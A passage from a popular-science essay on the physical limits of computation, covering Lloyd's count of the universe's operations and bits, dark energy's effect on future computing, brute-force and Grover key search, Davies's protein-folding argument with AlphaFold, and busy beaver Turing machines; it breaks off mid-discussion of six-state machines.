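Most of those operations could not have helped anyone on Earth, because their results would not have arrived yet. *Probing the Planck scale with quantum computation* (2026) counts only events in a computation's past light cone, those from which light could have arrived by now. In a universe containing only matter, this would leave exactly one operation in twenty. The actual expansion history leaves nearly the same share, about 10^121 operations.

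| Method | Operations |
|---|---|
| ρc^5 t^4/ħ, Lloyd's inputs | 2 × 10^119 |
| ρc^5 t^4/ħ, current measurements | 2 × 10^120 |
| (t/t_P)^2, Lloyd's age of the universe | 3 × 10^121 |
| (t/t_P)^2, current age | 7 × 10^121 |
| 2Et/(πħ), all matter now inside the horizon | 2 × 10^122 |
| The same, counting only results that could have reached Earth | 10^121 |

Every row assumes that matter can put its entire rest energy into computing and that each operation needs a new distinguishable state. Jordan showed that the second assumption is false in general. Real computers fall far short of all these figures. Lloyd's generous 2002 estimate was 10^31 operations, assuming a billion computers each performing 10^14 operations a second for about three years.

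### Memory in matter and in gravity

To find how many bits the universe can store, Lloyd again imagined that all its matter had turned into light, which at today's density would have a temperature of about 24 kelvin.

The number of bits follows from a rough count of photons. Suppose a box of side L contains photons of wavelength about λ, packed about as densely as heat radiation allows, with one photon in each cube of side λ. There are (L/λ)^3 of them, and each has an energy of about ħc/λ, so the total energy is E ≈ ħcL^3/λ^4. Solving for λ and putting it back into the count gives

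number of photons ≈ (EL/ħc)^(3/4)

Each photon carries about one bit. For the universe L is ct, so EL/ħc equals Et/ħ, which is the number of operations. Hence

bits ≈ (operations)^(3/4)

and 10^120 operations go with 10^90 bits. A fuller calculation with the current density gives 3 × 10^90 bits in a volume c^3 t^3, and 5 × 10^92 in the whole volume inside the particle horizon.

Gravity might store far more. In the 1990s Gerard 't Hooft and Leonard Susskind proposed that the area rule for a black hole's entropy sets a limit for any region. The holographic bound, as physicists call it, allows a region with boundary area A at most

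A/(4 l_P^2 ln 2) bits

where l_P is the Planck length. One argument for it relies on the second law, as Bekenstein's did. If a region held more information than this, adding matter until it collapsed would produce a black hole with less entropy than the region had before.

The holographic bound for a sphere of radius ct is about (t/t_P)^2 bits, the same as the number of operations the universe could have performed. Lloyd therefore put the universe's memory at 10^120 bits with gravity included. Using the current age and keeping all the numerical factors gives 3 × 10^122 bits. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) gives the universe's capacity as 10^120 operations on 10^120 bits, which is Lloyd's figure with gravity. The summary of Lloyd's paper gives 10^90 bits, the figure without gravity.

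The larger number rests on a conjecture. The collapse argument works for an object surrounded by empty space, but not for a region of an expanding universe evenly filled with matter. In such a region, the information in a sphere grows with the cube of its radius and the boundary area only with the square, so a large enough sphere would violate the bound. Raphael Bousso repaired the bound in 1999 by counting only the information that light rays pass through as they converge inwards from the boundary. Physicists have proved his version in special cases but not in general. The related Bekenstein bound also depends on unproved assumptions about quantum gravity, according to *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026). Nobody knows how to write a bit into gravity and read it back.

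### What the numbers count

Lloyd interpreted his totals in three ways. They could be the most computation that all the matter inside the horizon could have done, the least that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe, or the amount the universe has actually performed. He thought only the third interpretation was controversial.

If the numbers are read as a maximum, they hold whether or not anything in the universe actually computes. This reading is enough to set a limit on what observers inside the universe can compute.

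The claim about simulation is less secure than Lloyd suggested. He reasoned that a direct simulation needs at least as many operations as the total angle through which the universe's quantum state turns. That angle is the universe's energy multiplied by time and divided by ħ. But the angle also grows for a system of exactly definite energy, even though such a system never changes. Someone simulating a cold lump of iron could leave out the energy locked in its nuclei and still predict everything the iron does. Lloyd's figure is therefore the number of operations needed for one thorough kind of simulation, and a kind that needs fewer might be enough. If a simulation did need the full number, the simulator would need all the matter there is.

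On the third reading, the universe performs an operation whenever some part of its state turns through a quarter of a circle. Lloyd defended this by pointing out that a nuclear spin can represent a bit, that reversing the spin flips the bit, and that almost any interaction between particles can carry out quantum logic. He conceded that the universe isn't a digital computer running Linux or Windows, and left it to later research whether his definition of an operation suits the universe as a whole. By that definition, each kilogram of the cold iron performs about 5 × 10^50 operations per second while it sits unchanged, so "operation" here means something very different from what it means in computing.

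### The event horizon

The totals so far cover only the past. Even if the universe lasts forever, constant dark energy would keep the total number of possible operations finite.

When dark energy of constant density dominates, distances grow as e^(Ht) with H constant. At the rate that current measurements imply, they would double about every 12 billion years. The total distance that a light signal sent now can ever cover, measured on today's scale, is then

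c × (sum of e^(-Ht) over all future time) = c/H

or about 17 billion light years. A signal sent now from farther away will never reach Earth, because the space in between grows faster than the light can cross it. This boundary is called the event horizon. It encloses only about 5 per cent of the volume of the observable universe, so the light that distant galaxies are emitting today will mostly never arrive.

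An event horizon has an entropy proportional to its area, as a black hole's horizon does. Davies writes it in terms of the density ρ of dark energy as

S = 3kc^5/(8G^2 ħρ)

which comes to about 4 × 10^122 bits for the density he uses. He takes this to be the most information that a universe dominated by constant dark energy can ever contain, on the assumption that the holographic bound holds.

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman asked how much of this capacity a civilisation could use. They imagined self-copying machines that spread outwards from one place at almost the speed of light, convert matter into radiation, and beam the energy home. Machines that leave now can return energy only from within half the distance to the event horizon, a region with one eighth of the volume inside the horizon. The expansion of the universe also weakens the beams on the way.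 They calculated that one sixty-fourth of the energy of the matter inside the horizon would arrive, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

Their calculation underestimates the harvest at this step. It lowers the density of matter as space expands but doesn't enlarge the volume to match, although an expanding region keeps all its matter. Correcting this roughly triples the harvest.

Krauss and Starkman then worked out how many bits the energy could process. A universe with an event horizon has a faint background of heat radiation, at about 2 × 10^-30 kelvin, and keeping a computer colder than that takes a constant supply of energy. If processing each bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy at this temperature, the energy is enough for at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits, or about 4 × 10^120 with the correction. Letting the machines compute on the spot and send back only their results would yield about a sixth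 of the original total, because each machine has limited time before its signals can no longer reach home. From the original figure, they inferred that computing power could not keep doubling at its historical pace for more than about 600 years.

The number of bits that the whole future allows is thus close to Lloyd's estimate for the whole past, and about a hundred times below the event horizon's entropy. But kT ln 2 is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and a reversible computer erases few. Running at the limiting speed, such a computer could use the harvested energy to perform 10^120 operations in about 150 billion years and then continue. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) recounts an earlier stage of this dispute, in which Krauss and Starkman accepted that reversible computing was possible in theory but objected that a computer must eventually erase something. Their figure is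 best understood as a limit on erasures, and nobody has shown how many useful operations a computer could perform per erasure.

### If dark energy is weakening

All of this assumes that dark energy stays constant, which recent observations have put in doubt. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey in Arizona, maps tens of millions of galaxies in three dimensions. Sound waves in the early universe left a characteristic spacing between galaxies, so the apparent size of that spacing at different distances shows how fast space was expanding at different times. Results from DESI's first three years of data, published in March 2025, suggest that the expansion is still accelerating but the acceleration is fading.

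Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. If w is exactly -1, the density stays constant as space expands. It falls if w is above -1 and rises if w is below. The usual test allows w to change in a straight line,

w = w0 + wa(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. Constant dark energy has w0 = -1 and wa = 0.

*Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) reports that DESI's data favour a changing w by 3.1 sigma when combined with the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe. Adding type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose true brightness astronomers can estimate, gave between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on which of three supernova collections was used. A constant w would produce a 3 sigma discrepancy by chance about once in 370 tries. Particle physicists usually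 require 5 sigma, about one in 1.7 million, before they announce a discovery.

Since then the three results have moved closer together, as Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Supernovae Unite*. Recalibrating the collection that had given 4.2 sigma reduced its result to about 3.2. Better estimates of the mass of the galaxies in which the stars exploded raised the weakest result from 2.8 to 3.2 and lowered the other from 3.8 to 3.4. Camilleri and colleagues then merged two of the collections into one of 2,884 supernovae and found 3.3 sigma, with w0 = -0.86 and wa = -0.60. But a Bayesian comparison, which penalises the changing model for its extra parameters, showed only a weak preference for it.

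The hint doesn't depend on any single kind of measurement. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) combined DESI's data with the microwave background and the complete Dark Energy Survey, which also measures how the gravity of matter distorts the images of distant galaxies. The combined data gave 3.0 sigma. Leaving out each kind of data in turn gave 2.3 to 3.2 sigma, and without the supernovae it was 2.6. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis of data from the South Pole Telescope, is a little less favourable, with results using two of the three supernova collections now below 3 sigma.

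Nearby supernovae remain a weak point. Regnault (2026), in *The Lemaître project*, calculates that the whole discrepancy corresponds to a shift of about 0.04 magnitudes in their distances, or roughly 4 per cent in brightness, so a small calibration error could account for a large part of it. His project is preparing an independent test with about 3,300 supernovae that no earlier analysis of cosmic expansion has used. The results are still hidden from the researchers while they check their methods. Schilling found specialists divided. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, is convinced by the DESI result, but the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the team's interpretation is wrong.

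Even a confirmed change in w would leave the future open, since the straight line used to describe w only summarises the past. With the values of Camilleri and colleagues, w was about -1.16 when the universe was half its present size and crossed -1 about 3.5 billion years ago. Extending the line gives w = -0.26 when the universe is twice its present size, too weak to drive acceleration, and w then keeps rising for ever. Few physicists would treat this extrapolation as a forecast.

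*Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) distinguishes three possible fates of the universe, with very different limits on computation. In one, dark energy would regain its strength, the expansion would keep accelerating, and a limit like Krauss and Starkman's would still apply. Krauss and Starkman found that the limit is much tighter if w, dark energy's equation-of-state parameter, is below -1, because the event horizon shrinks and its temperature rises.

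Dark energy might instead fade away while expansion continues. If matter dominates again, distances grow as t^(2/3), and the distance that light can cover, the sum of c/t^(2/3) over all future time, has no upper limit, so there is no event horizon. *Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI* (2025) reaches this conclusion for a model in which acceleration is temporary. So does *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026), where acceleration ends between 27 and 92 billion years from now, depending on the data and the version of the model. More matter would keep coming within reach, and the number of possible operations would keep growing as the square of the universe's age. The background temperature could also fall arbitrarily close to absolute zero. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) recalls the physicist Freeman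 Dyson's finding that life in an ever-expanding universe could process unlimited information with finite energy, and this possibility would be open again. It depends on living ever more slowly and at ever lower temperatures, with long periods of hibernation.

Finally, the density of dark energy might turn negative, and expansion would eventually reverse into a collapse. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted a model of this type and found a 93.8 per cent probability that the universe will collapse. That probability holds only for his model and starting assumptions, and the data alone don't support so definite a conclusion. In another model, from *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025), the universe ends at an age of 33.3 billion years. Lloyd's formula then gives about 4 × 10^122 operations from beginning to end, six times the total so far. Lloyd's calculation for the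 early universe also works in reverse, and it gives a finite number of operations during the final collapse, even though the energy of radiation grows without limit as space shrinks.

None of these possibilities changes the estimate for the past by much, because it depends mainly on the energy of matter.

### The budget in powers of two

The observable universe is limited to about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits, or up to about 10^122 bits if gravity can store information. Powers of two are easier to use for problems made of yes-or-no choices. Since 10 is about 2^3.322, 10^120 is about 2^399, 10^90 is about 2^299 and 10^122 is about 2^405.

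A computer that checked one combination per operation could go through every setting of 398 yes-or-no variables with 10^120 operations, but not every setting of 399. The thousandfold disagreement between estimates makes little difference, because 10^119 operations would be enough for 395 variables and 10^122 for 405. Doubling the universe's age would quadruple the number of operations, which would allow two more variables.

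## A cipher key and a protein's shape

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret string of bits called a key. Someone who intercepts the scrambled text and knows how the cipher works can try one key after another until the text makes sense, a method called exhaustive search. AES, the most widely used cipher, allows keys of up to 256 bits. There are 2^256 such keys, about 1.2 × 10^77, so a search that used one operation per key would fall far below the universe's limit of 10^120 operations, or about 2^399. A 512-bit key has 1.3 × 10^154 possible values, about 10^34 times that limit.

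Computers now predict the shapes of most proteins, although a protein, like a cipher key, has too many possibilities to check one by one. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it can do. A chain of a few hundred amino acids has more conceivable shapes than the number of operations the universe has performed, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

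### Trying every key

Even a search that the universe has enough computing capacity to complete can be far beyond what anyone could carry out. At one operation per key, Lloyd's one-kilogram ultimate laptop could try every 128-bit key in less than a trillionth of a second, but trying every 256-bit key would take it 7 × 10^18 years, about 500 million times the age of the universe.

A conventional computer also needs a minimum amount of energy to erase bits, known as Landauer's limit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* calculates this minimum for a machine that counts through the keys in binary. Each step of the count changes two bits on average and resets one of them from 1 to 0, which takes at least kT ln 2 of energy. At the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, 2.7 kelvin, counting through every 256-bit key would take 3 × 10^54 joules, the rest energy of 17 million Suns. All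 the light that the Sun will emit over the next five billion years would supply enough energy to count through about three keys in every 100 billion.

Omohundro (2014), in *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits*, wrote out a 500-bit key as a string of 84 characters and argued that even the entire universe could not find it by searching. His argument counts one operation per possible key, which is right for a machine that checks keys one at a time, but in 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that needs far fewer checks.

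### How Grover's search works

A quantum computer can hold a superposition of all N possible keys. Each key has an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability that a measurement would give that key. At the start all the amplitudes are equal. Each round of the search then takes two steps:

1. The computer tests the whole superposition at once, in a way that reverses the sign of the right key's amplitude.
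2. It reflects every amplitude about the average of them all, so that an amplitude a becomes 2 × average − a.

With four keys, every amplitude starts at 1/2. The first step changes the right key's amplitude to −1/2, which lowers the average to 1/4. The second step changes the three wrong amplitudes to 0 and the right one to 1, so a single round finds the key with certainty.

The state is like an arrow that starts almost at right angles to the correct key and turns towards it by about 2/√N radians per round, so each round achieves less when there are more keys. The arrow has to turn through about a quarter of a circle, or π/2 radians, which takes about (π/4)√N rounds. The search must stop then, because further rounds turn the arrow past the correct key and the probability of finding it falls again.

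| Key length in bits | Possible keys | Rounds of Grover's search |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| 256 | 1.2 × 10^77 | 2.7 × 10^38 |
| 512 | 1.3 × 10^154 | 9 × 10^76 |

By this count the whole universe could search for a 512-bit key as easily as it could try every 256-bit key. But the rounds have to follow one another in a single machine. After a tenth of its run, an ordinary search has a 10 per cent chance of having found the key, while Grover's has only about 2.4 per cent, because the probability at first grows with the square of the number of rounds. Dividing the keys among 100 quantum computers therefore makes the search only 10 times faster. If p machines each run D rounds, together they cover about

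1.6 × p × D^2 keys

Zalka proved in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* that no quantum method can do better than Grover's algorithm when the only way to learn about a key is to test it. The proof compares the real search with one in which the test rejects every key. To find the right key, the machine must end in a clearly different state in the two cases. One test can move the state by at most twice the amplitude that the machine gives to the right key. The squares of the amplitudes add up to 1 over all the keys, so the machine can't give every key a large amplitude at once. Summed over all N possible right keys, the squared differences between the final states are at most 4D^2 after D tests. Success needs a sum of about 2N, so D must grow as √N. If p machines each make D tests, the sum is at most 4pD^2, even if the machines share entangled states.

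A quantum computer that completes one round every microsecond would cover 1.6 × 10^27 keys in a year. Finding a 128-bit key in that time would take about 200 billion such computers, and finding a 256-bit key would take 7 × 10^49, about half the number of atoms in the Earth.

If p machines each run D rounds of Grover's search, the total number of rounds, p × D, can't exceed 10^120 in our universe. By the same formula, the machines can then cover at most about 10^120 × 1.6 D keys. To cover every 512-bit key, each machine would have to run nearly 10^34 rounds, or about 2 × 10^16 rounds a second since the Big Bang. If no round can be shorter than the Planck time, D is at most 8 × 10^60, and the limit is a key of about 600 bits. Omohundro's 500-bit key is within that limit, but only if the whole universe consists of perfect quantum computers.

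### What a quantum search costs in energy

The Margolus-Levitin theorem hardly restricts Grover's search. The whole run takes the machine from its starting state to one distinguishable state, the right key, so the theorem demands only an energy of h/4t for a search lasting a time t. *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* proposes a stronger bound. It considers the highest energy that occurs in the machine's state instead of the average, on the grounds that the battery must be able to supply it. To find an n-bit key with probability P in time t, the machine then needs at least

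W = (ħ/t) × √(P × 2^n − 1)

The paper also describes a search that reaches this bound. The machine uses two constant interactions instead of separate gates. One interaction singles out the starting superposition, and the other singles out the right key. With the same energy, the machine works about π times faster than a gate-by-gate version.

An ideal machine of this kind with a 65-megawatt power supply, typical of a large data centre, would find a 256-bit key in less than a tenth of a second. A conventional data centre with the same power supply, at room temperature, would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding a 128-bit key in five years. A key would need 394 bits to limit the quantum machine to the same 1 per cent chance in five years. The usual advice is to double the length of a key to protect against quantum computers, but the paper concludes that tripling it would be safer.

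At the extreme, the paper considers converting all the matter inside the event horizon into energy, 4.6 × 10^69 joules, and using it to run a single computer for 100 trillion years, until stars stop forming. This computer could find a key of about 830 bits. The paper treats this figure as an upper limit, and it is a very generous one. That much energy would form a black hole unless it filled a sphere with a radius of at least 8 billion light years, yet the calculation ignores the time signals need to cross the machine. The interactions would also have to act 10^60 times faster than once per Planck time. With one round per Planck time and the same energy and duration, the limit falls to about 630 bits.

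The bound also depends on the sign of the interactions. In the paper's design, they raise the energy of the states that the search passes through. If they lowered it by the same amount, the search would run at the same speed, but the machine would stay extremely close to its lowest possible energy, and the energy needed above that level would drop back to h/4t. The strength of the interactions would then limit the search, as in Jordan's designs. No one knows how to build an interaction that responds to the right AES key without first running the cipher, which takes thousands of gates.

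A machine that works against friction faces much higher costs. Perlner and Liu (2017), in *Thermodynamic Analysis of Classical and Quantum Search Algorithms*, considered reversible computers that random heat motion pushes backwards and forwards through their steps. A small amount of energy per step keeps them moving forwards on average. For G steps in a time t, this amount is about ħG/t, which makes ħG^2/t in total. Grover's search takes about √N steps, so it dissipates about

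ħN/t

Finding a 256-bit key in five years would then take 8 × 10^34 joules, more than the Sun emits in six years. The frictionless machine would need less than a thousandth of a joule.

Perlner and Liu found that a classical search can match Grover's in energy use. Suppose M tiny computers, powered only by the random motion of heat, try keys at random. Setting one up takes about kT of energy, and heat can drive it through at most about kTt/ħ steps in time t. Searching N keys requires M × kTt/ħ to be at least N, so the total set-up energy MkT is again at least ħN/t. But at room temperature, a five-year search for a 256-bit key would take 2 × 10^55 of these computers, one for every 60 or so atoms in the Sun. Perlner and Liu conclude that Grover's practical advantage depends on how cheap memory becomes.

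### Ciphers that fall to a shortcut

Zalka's proof applies only when the attacker can do nothing but test keys. Real ciphers have structure that an attacker can study. RSA, which protects much of the web's traffic, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is the public key. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit RSA number with about 2,700 years of processor time, without having to test each of the more than 10^122 primes of the right length.

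Bremermann recognised this when he published his limit. *Transcomputational Problems*, a blog post about his 1962 paper, quotes his advice for problems with vast numbers of possibilities: "We must look for quality, for refinements, for tricks."

A shortcut can be faster in theory but useless at any practical size. Lattice ciphers, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers, rely on hard problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some versions use grids with extra algebraic structure to make the cipher more efficient. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by one of its models, that exploits this structure. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that a structured grid is easier to break than an ordinary one of similar size once its degree, n, is extremely large.

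The standard lattice schemes ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions. That is more than the universe could perform, though older attacks need far fewer. CIRG expects the attack to improve, so the estimate may fall.

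A result from October 2026 is more extreme. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time needed to find out whether a logical formula can be true must grow exponentially with its number of variables. A model built by OpenAI refuted this assumption, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a faster algorithm. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm only tries every combination of values unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The universe can store at most about 2^405 bits, so nobody will ever write down a formula on which the algorithm saves time.

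Nobody has proved that AES has no useful shortcut. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports better attacks on weakened versions of AES that run fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher, but these attacks don't affect systems in use. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's cyber security agency confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice attack (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Neither government has named the algorithms.

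A one-time pad, which uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it, is safe from any amount of computing. Someone who tried every key would produce every possible message of that length and lack the data to tell which one the sender wrote. With AES, a few blocks of scrambled text and their originals normally determine the key. If an AES-like cipher had a long enough key, an attacker with those blocks would have enough data to determine it but could not do the computation needed to find it.

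### Davies's argument from proteins

In 2004 Davies used the limit on how much the universe can compute to argue that life may follow laws of its own. Philosophers call a property of a system strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from the system's parts and the laws those parts obey. In 1925 C. D. Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could see every atom and perform any calculation, and asked whether it could predict a compound's properties without having observed a sample. Most physicists assume that it could, which would rule out strong emergence.

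Davies limited both the archangel and Laplace's intellect to the universe's own resources. On Landauer's view of physics, if predicting a system from the laws for its atoms takes more than about 10^120 operations, those laws make no definite prediction about it. An additional law could then govern the system without contradicting them.

He then estimated where this begins. A chain of n amino acids can have 20^n different sequences, and he assumed that each amino acid can take 5 orientations, which gives 5^n shapes per sequence. The total is

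20^n × 5^n = 100^n = 10^(2n)

This exceeds 10^120 when n is greater than 60. Counting only the sequences raises the threshold to 92. For genes, which have four kinds of unit, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 200 units. Real proteins have between about 60 and 1,000 amino acids, and most genes are somewhat longer than 200 units. Davies found the agreement striking because nothing in the calculation comes from biology. He suggested that what proteins do may be partly a strongly emergent property.

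He set out to test the claim that nobody could deduce what a given string of amino acids does, but his count of 10^(2n) is for surveying every possible protein of length n. A given string has only 5^n possible shapes, a number that passes 10^120 at 172 amino acids.

Davies noted that the threshold also rises over time, because the budget grows as the universe ages. When the universe was a tenth of its present age, the budget was a hundred times smaller and the threshold was 59. A chain of 60 amino acids would have been open to new laws then but would not be now. Anyone who thinks that physical laws depend on what is calculable has to accept this odd consequence.

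### Why counting shapes proves little

As with the courier's routes, the number of shapes is a limit only if they all have to be tried. A chain of 100 amino acids has 5^100 shapes, or 8 × 10^69. At 10 trillion shapes a second, it would need about 10^49 years to go through them all. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that proteins can't fold this way. Davies made the same observation in his paper and accepted that shortcuts exist in nature.

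A combination lock with 100 dials of five positions each has 8 × 10^69 settings, but if each dial clicks at the right position, a thief can set the dials one by one in at most 500 tries. Cipher designers deliberately avoid giving such clues, so decrypting with a key that has only one wrong bit gives text as garbled as any other wrong key does. A folding protein is somewhere in between, because many partial folds already have lower energy than the loose chain. The chain therefore tends to keep them, although it can get stuck in a wrong one.

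The universe's budget also provides a direct argument against Davies's conclusion. By Lloyd's limit, a protein with 100 amino acids, which has a mass of about 2 × 10^-23 kilograms, can perform at most 10^25 operations in a millisecond, long enough for many small proteins to fold. The water around it might raise the figure a thousandfold. If the fold takes so few operations in nature, a quantum computer that simulated the atoms should not need anywhere near the universe's budget of 10^120.

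Classical computers have also simulated protein folding from the forces between atoms. In 2011, researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate 12 small proteins with between 10 and 80 amino acids. All 12 folded into shapes close to the measured ones. The researchers had fitted the forces to experiments on small molecules but had not given the program the final shapes. The largest protein exceeded Davies's threshold of 60 amino acids.

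### What AlphaFold predicts

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, takes a different kind of shortcut. It compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. Positions that tend to change together during evolution often touch in the folded protein. A neural network trained on about 170,000 measured structures turns these hints into coordinates for the atoms.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a regular contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best team. A prediction takes minutes to hours on a single graphics processor. Since 2022 a public database has offered predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those that biologists had catalogued at the time. Two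 of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins.

In its 2021 predictions for human proteins, AlphaFold placed 58 per cent of the amino acids with confidence, including 36 per cent of the total with very high confidence. Many of the rest belong to stretches that have no fixed shape on their own, so no single structure could be right for them.

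AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules. On one standard test it placed small molecules within 2 ångströms of their measured positions in about three quarters of cases. RNA molecules, antibodies and very large assemblies have proved harder to predict than single proteins.

Other failures show that these programs recognise patterns more than they calculate forces. Some proteins switch between two folds, and Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter found in 2022 that AlphaFold 2 predicted only one of them in 94 per cent of the cases they tested. In 2025 researchers at the University of Basel changed the amino acids in a protein's binding site so that its usual molecule should no longer bind, but AlphaFold 3 and similar programs often still placed the molecule there.

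A defender of Broad could reply that AlphaFold differs from his archangel because it was trained on 170,000 samples. AlphaFold's success indeed does not show that anyone can deduce a shape from the laws for atoms alone, though the 2011 simulations come closer to showing that. The difference hardly matters for Davies's argument, which depends on every method of prediction needing too much computation. AlphaFold makes each prediction in fewer than 10^22 operations.

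### From shape to function

Davies's own example was a protein's function, which its shape alone does not determine. In ducks, a single protein works as an enzyme in the heart and as transparent packing material in the lens of the eye. Nobody could learn both roles from its structure alone, since they also depend on the tissue around it. A calculation that included the tissue would be much larger, but nothing suggests that it would need 10^120 operations, and the processes in cells that determine the protein's role use a tiny fraction of that number. The example shows only that a protein's function depends on its surroundings, which does not require new laws of physics.

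Finding a protein for a given function is closer to the search for a key, because the designer has to choose among 20^n sequences for a chain of n amino acids. But many proteins can do the same job, whereas a cipher has one right key. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about 6 × 10^12 random proteins, each with a stretch of 80 random amino acids, and looked for any that bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They found four unrelated families and estimated that about one random protein in 10^11 would work. A test tube can hold 10^11 candidates, but not all 20^80 (about 10^104) possible sequences. Finding the best sequence for a job is harder, and no known method is guaranteed to do it for long chains.

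Showing that a limit holds for every method requires a proof that covers them all, and Larry Stockmeyer produced one for a problem in logic. According to *Transcomputational Problems*, he proved that any circuit able to judge all formulas of a certain kind that fit into eight lines of 80 characters must have more logic gates than the observable universe has atoms. The post adds that a small program might still judge every formula that anyone could produce.

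Davies's count of sequences supports a similar limit. A table that gave one bit of information about every possible protein of 100 amino acids, such as whether it binds ATP, would have 10^130 entries. The universe can hold at most about 10^122 bits, so it could never store the full table. The same is true for any chain longer than 93 amino acids, a threshold close to Davies's 92. No better algorithm can raise this threshold, because there are too many entries to write down, though any single entry might take only a few minutes to work out.

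## A six-state Turing machine in a finite universe

A table of every protein is too big for the universe to store. Even rules that fit on one line of text may take more steps to follow than the universe can perform. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that follows such rules. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, a head that rests on one cell, and a fixed number of internal states. At each step the machine reads the symbol under the head, and a rule for that symbol and the current state determines what to write, which way to move the head, and which state comes next. The tape has no end, so the machine never runs out of memory.

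This is a complete Turing machine with two states, A and B:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move right, halt |

If it starts in state A on a tape full of 0s, it halts after six steps and leaves four 1s on the tape. Machines with more states work the same way, and some can carry out any computation a modern computer can.

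### Why no program can judge every program

Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable is short. Suppose someone had written a program H that reads the text of any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use H to write another program, D. D reads the text of a program p, uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.

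When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H outputs "halts" and halts if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. The contrary voter makes the forecast wrong in the same way.

### The busy beaver numbers

In 1962 Tibor Radó used the halting problem to define a sequence of numbers. S(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state Turing machine can take before halting, if it starts on a tape of 0s. Radó called a machine that takes this many steps a busy beaver. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives all the known values, which are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 for n = 1 to 5.

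An algorithm that could calculate S(n) for every n could solve the halting problem by running an n-state machine for S(n) steps. If the machine were still running after that, it would never halt. So no algorithm can calculate S(n) for every n. The same argument rules out any algorithm that always gives a number at least as large as S(n), so S(n) eventually grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

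In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps before halting. A year later Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove it was the longest-running. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online group of mostly amateurs, set out in 2022 to prove it. In 2024 a contributor using the pseudonym mxdys completed the proof in Coq, a program that checks every logical step. The July 2026 issue of the group's newsletter, BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR*, reports that contributors have since translated the proof into Lean, another proof checker.

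A five-state machine has ten rules with 21 possible versions each, which makes about 16.7 trillion machines. Leaving out duplicates reduced this to 181,385,789. Those that halt are easy to deal with, because a computer can run 47 million steps in a moment. The others need a proof that they run forever. Most of these proofs find a set of situations that includes the start, that no rule leads out of, and in which the machine never halts. Similarly, a chess bishop on a white square can never reach a black one, because each of its moves ends on another white square.

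Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into an endless loop. A computer simulating it at a billion steps a second would take about 10^35 years to reach the loop.

### Six states

For six-state machines, the gap between what we can prove and what we can learn by running them is even wider. Some run for so long that describing the number of steps takes tetration, or repeated exponentiation. In this notation, 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10), a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and 10↑↑4 is 10 raised to that power. According to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), 10↑↑4 has far more digits than the universe has atoms.

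The longest-running six-state machine known, which mxdys found in June 2025, halts after more than

10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8)) steps

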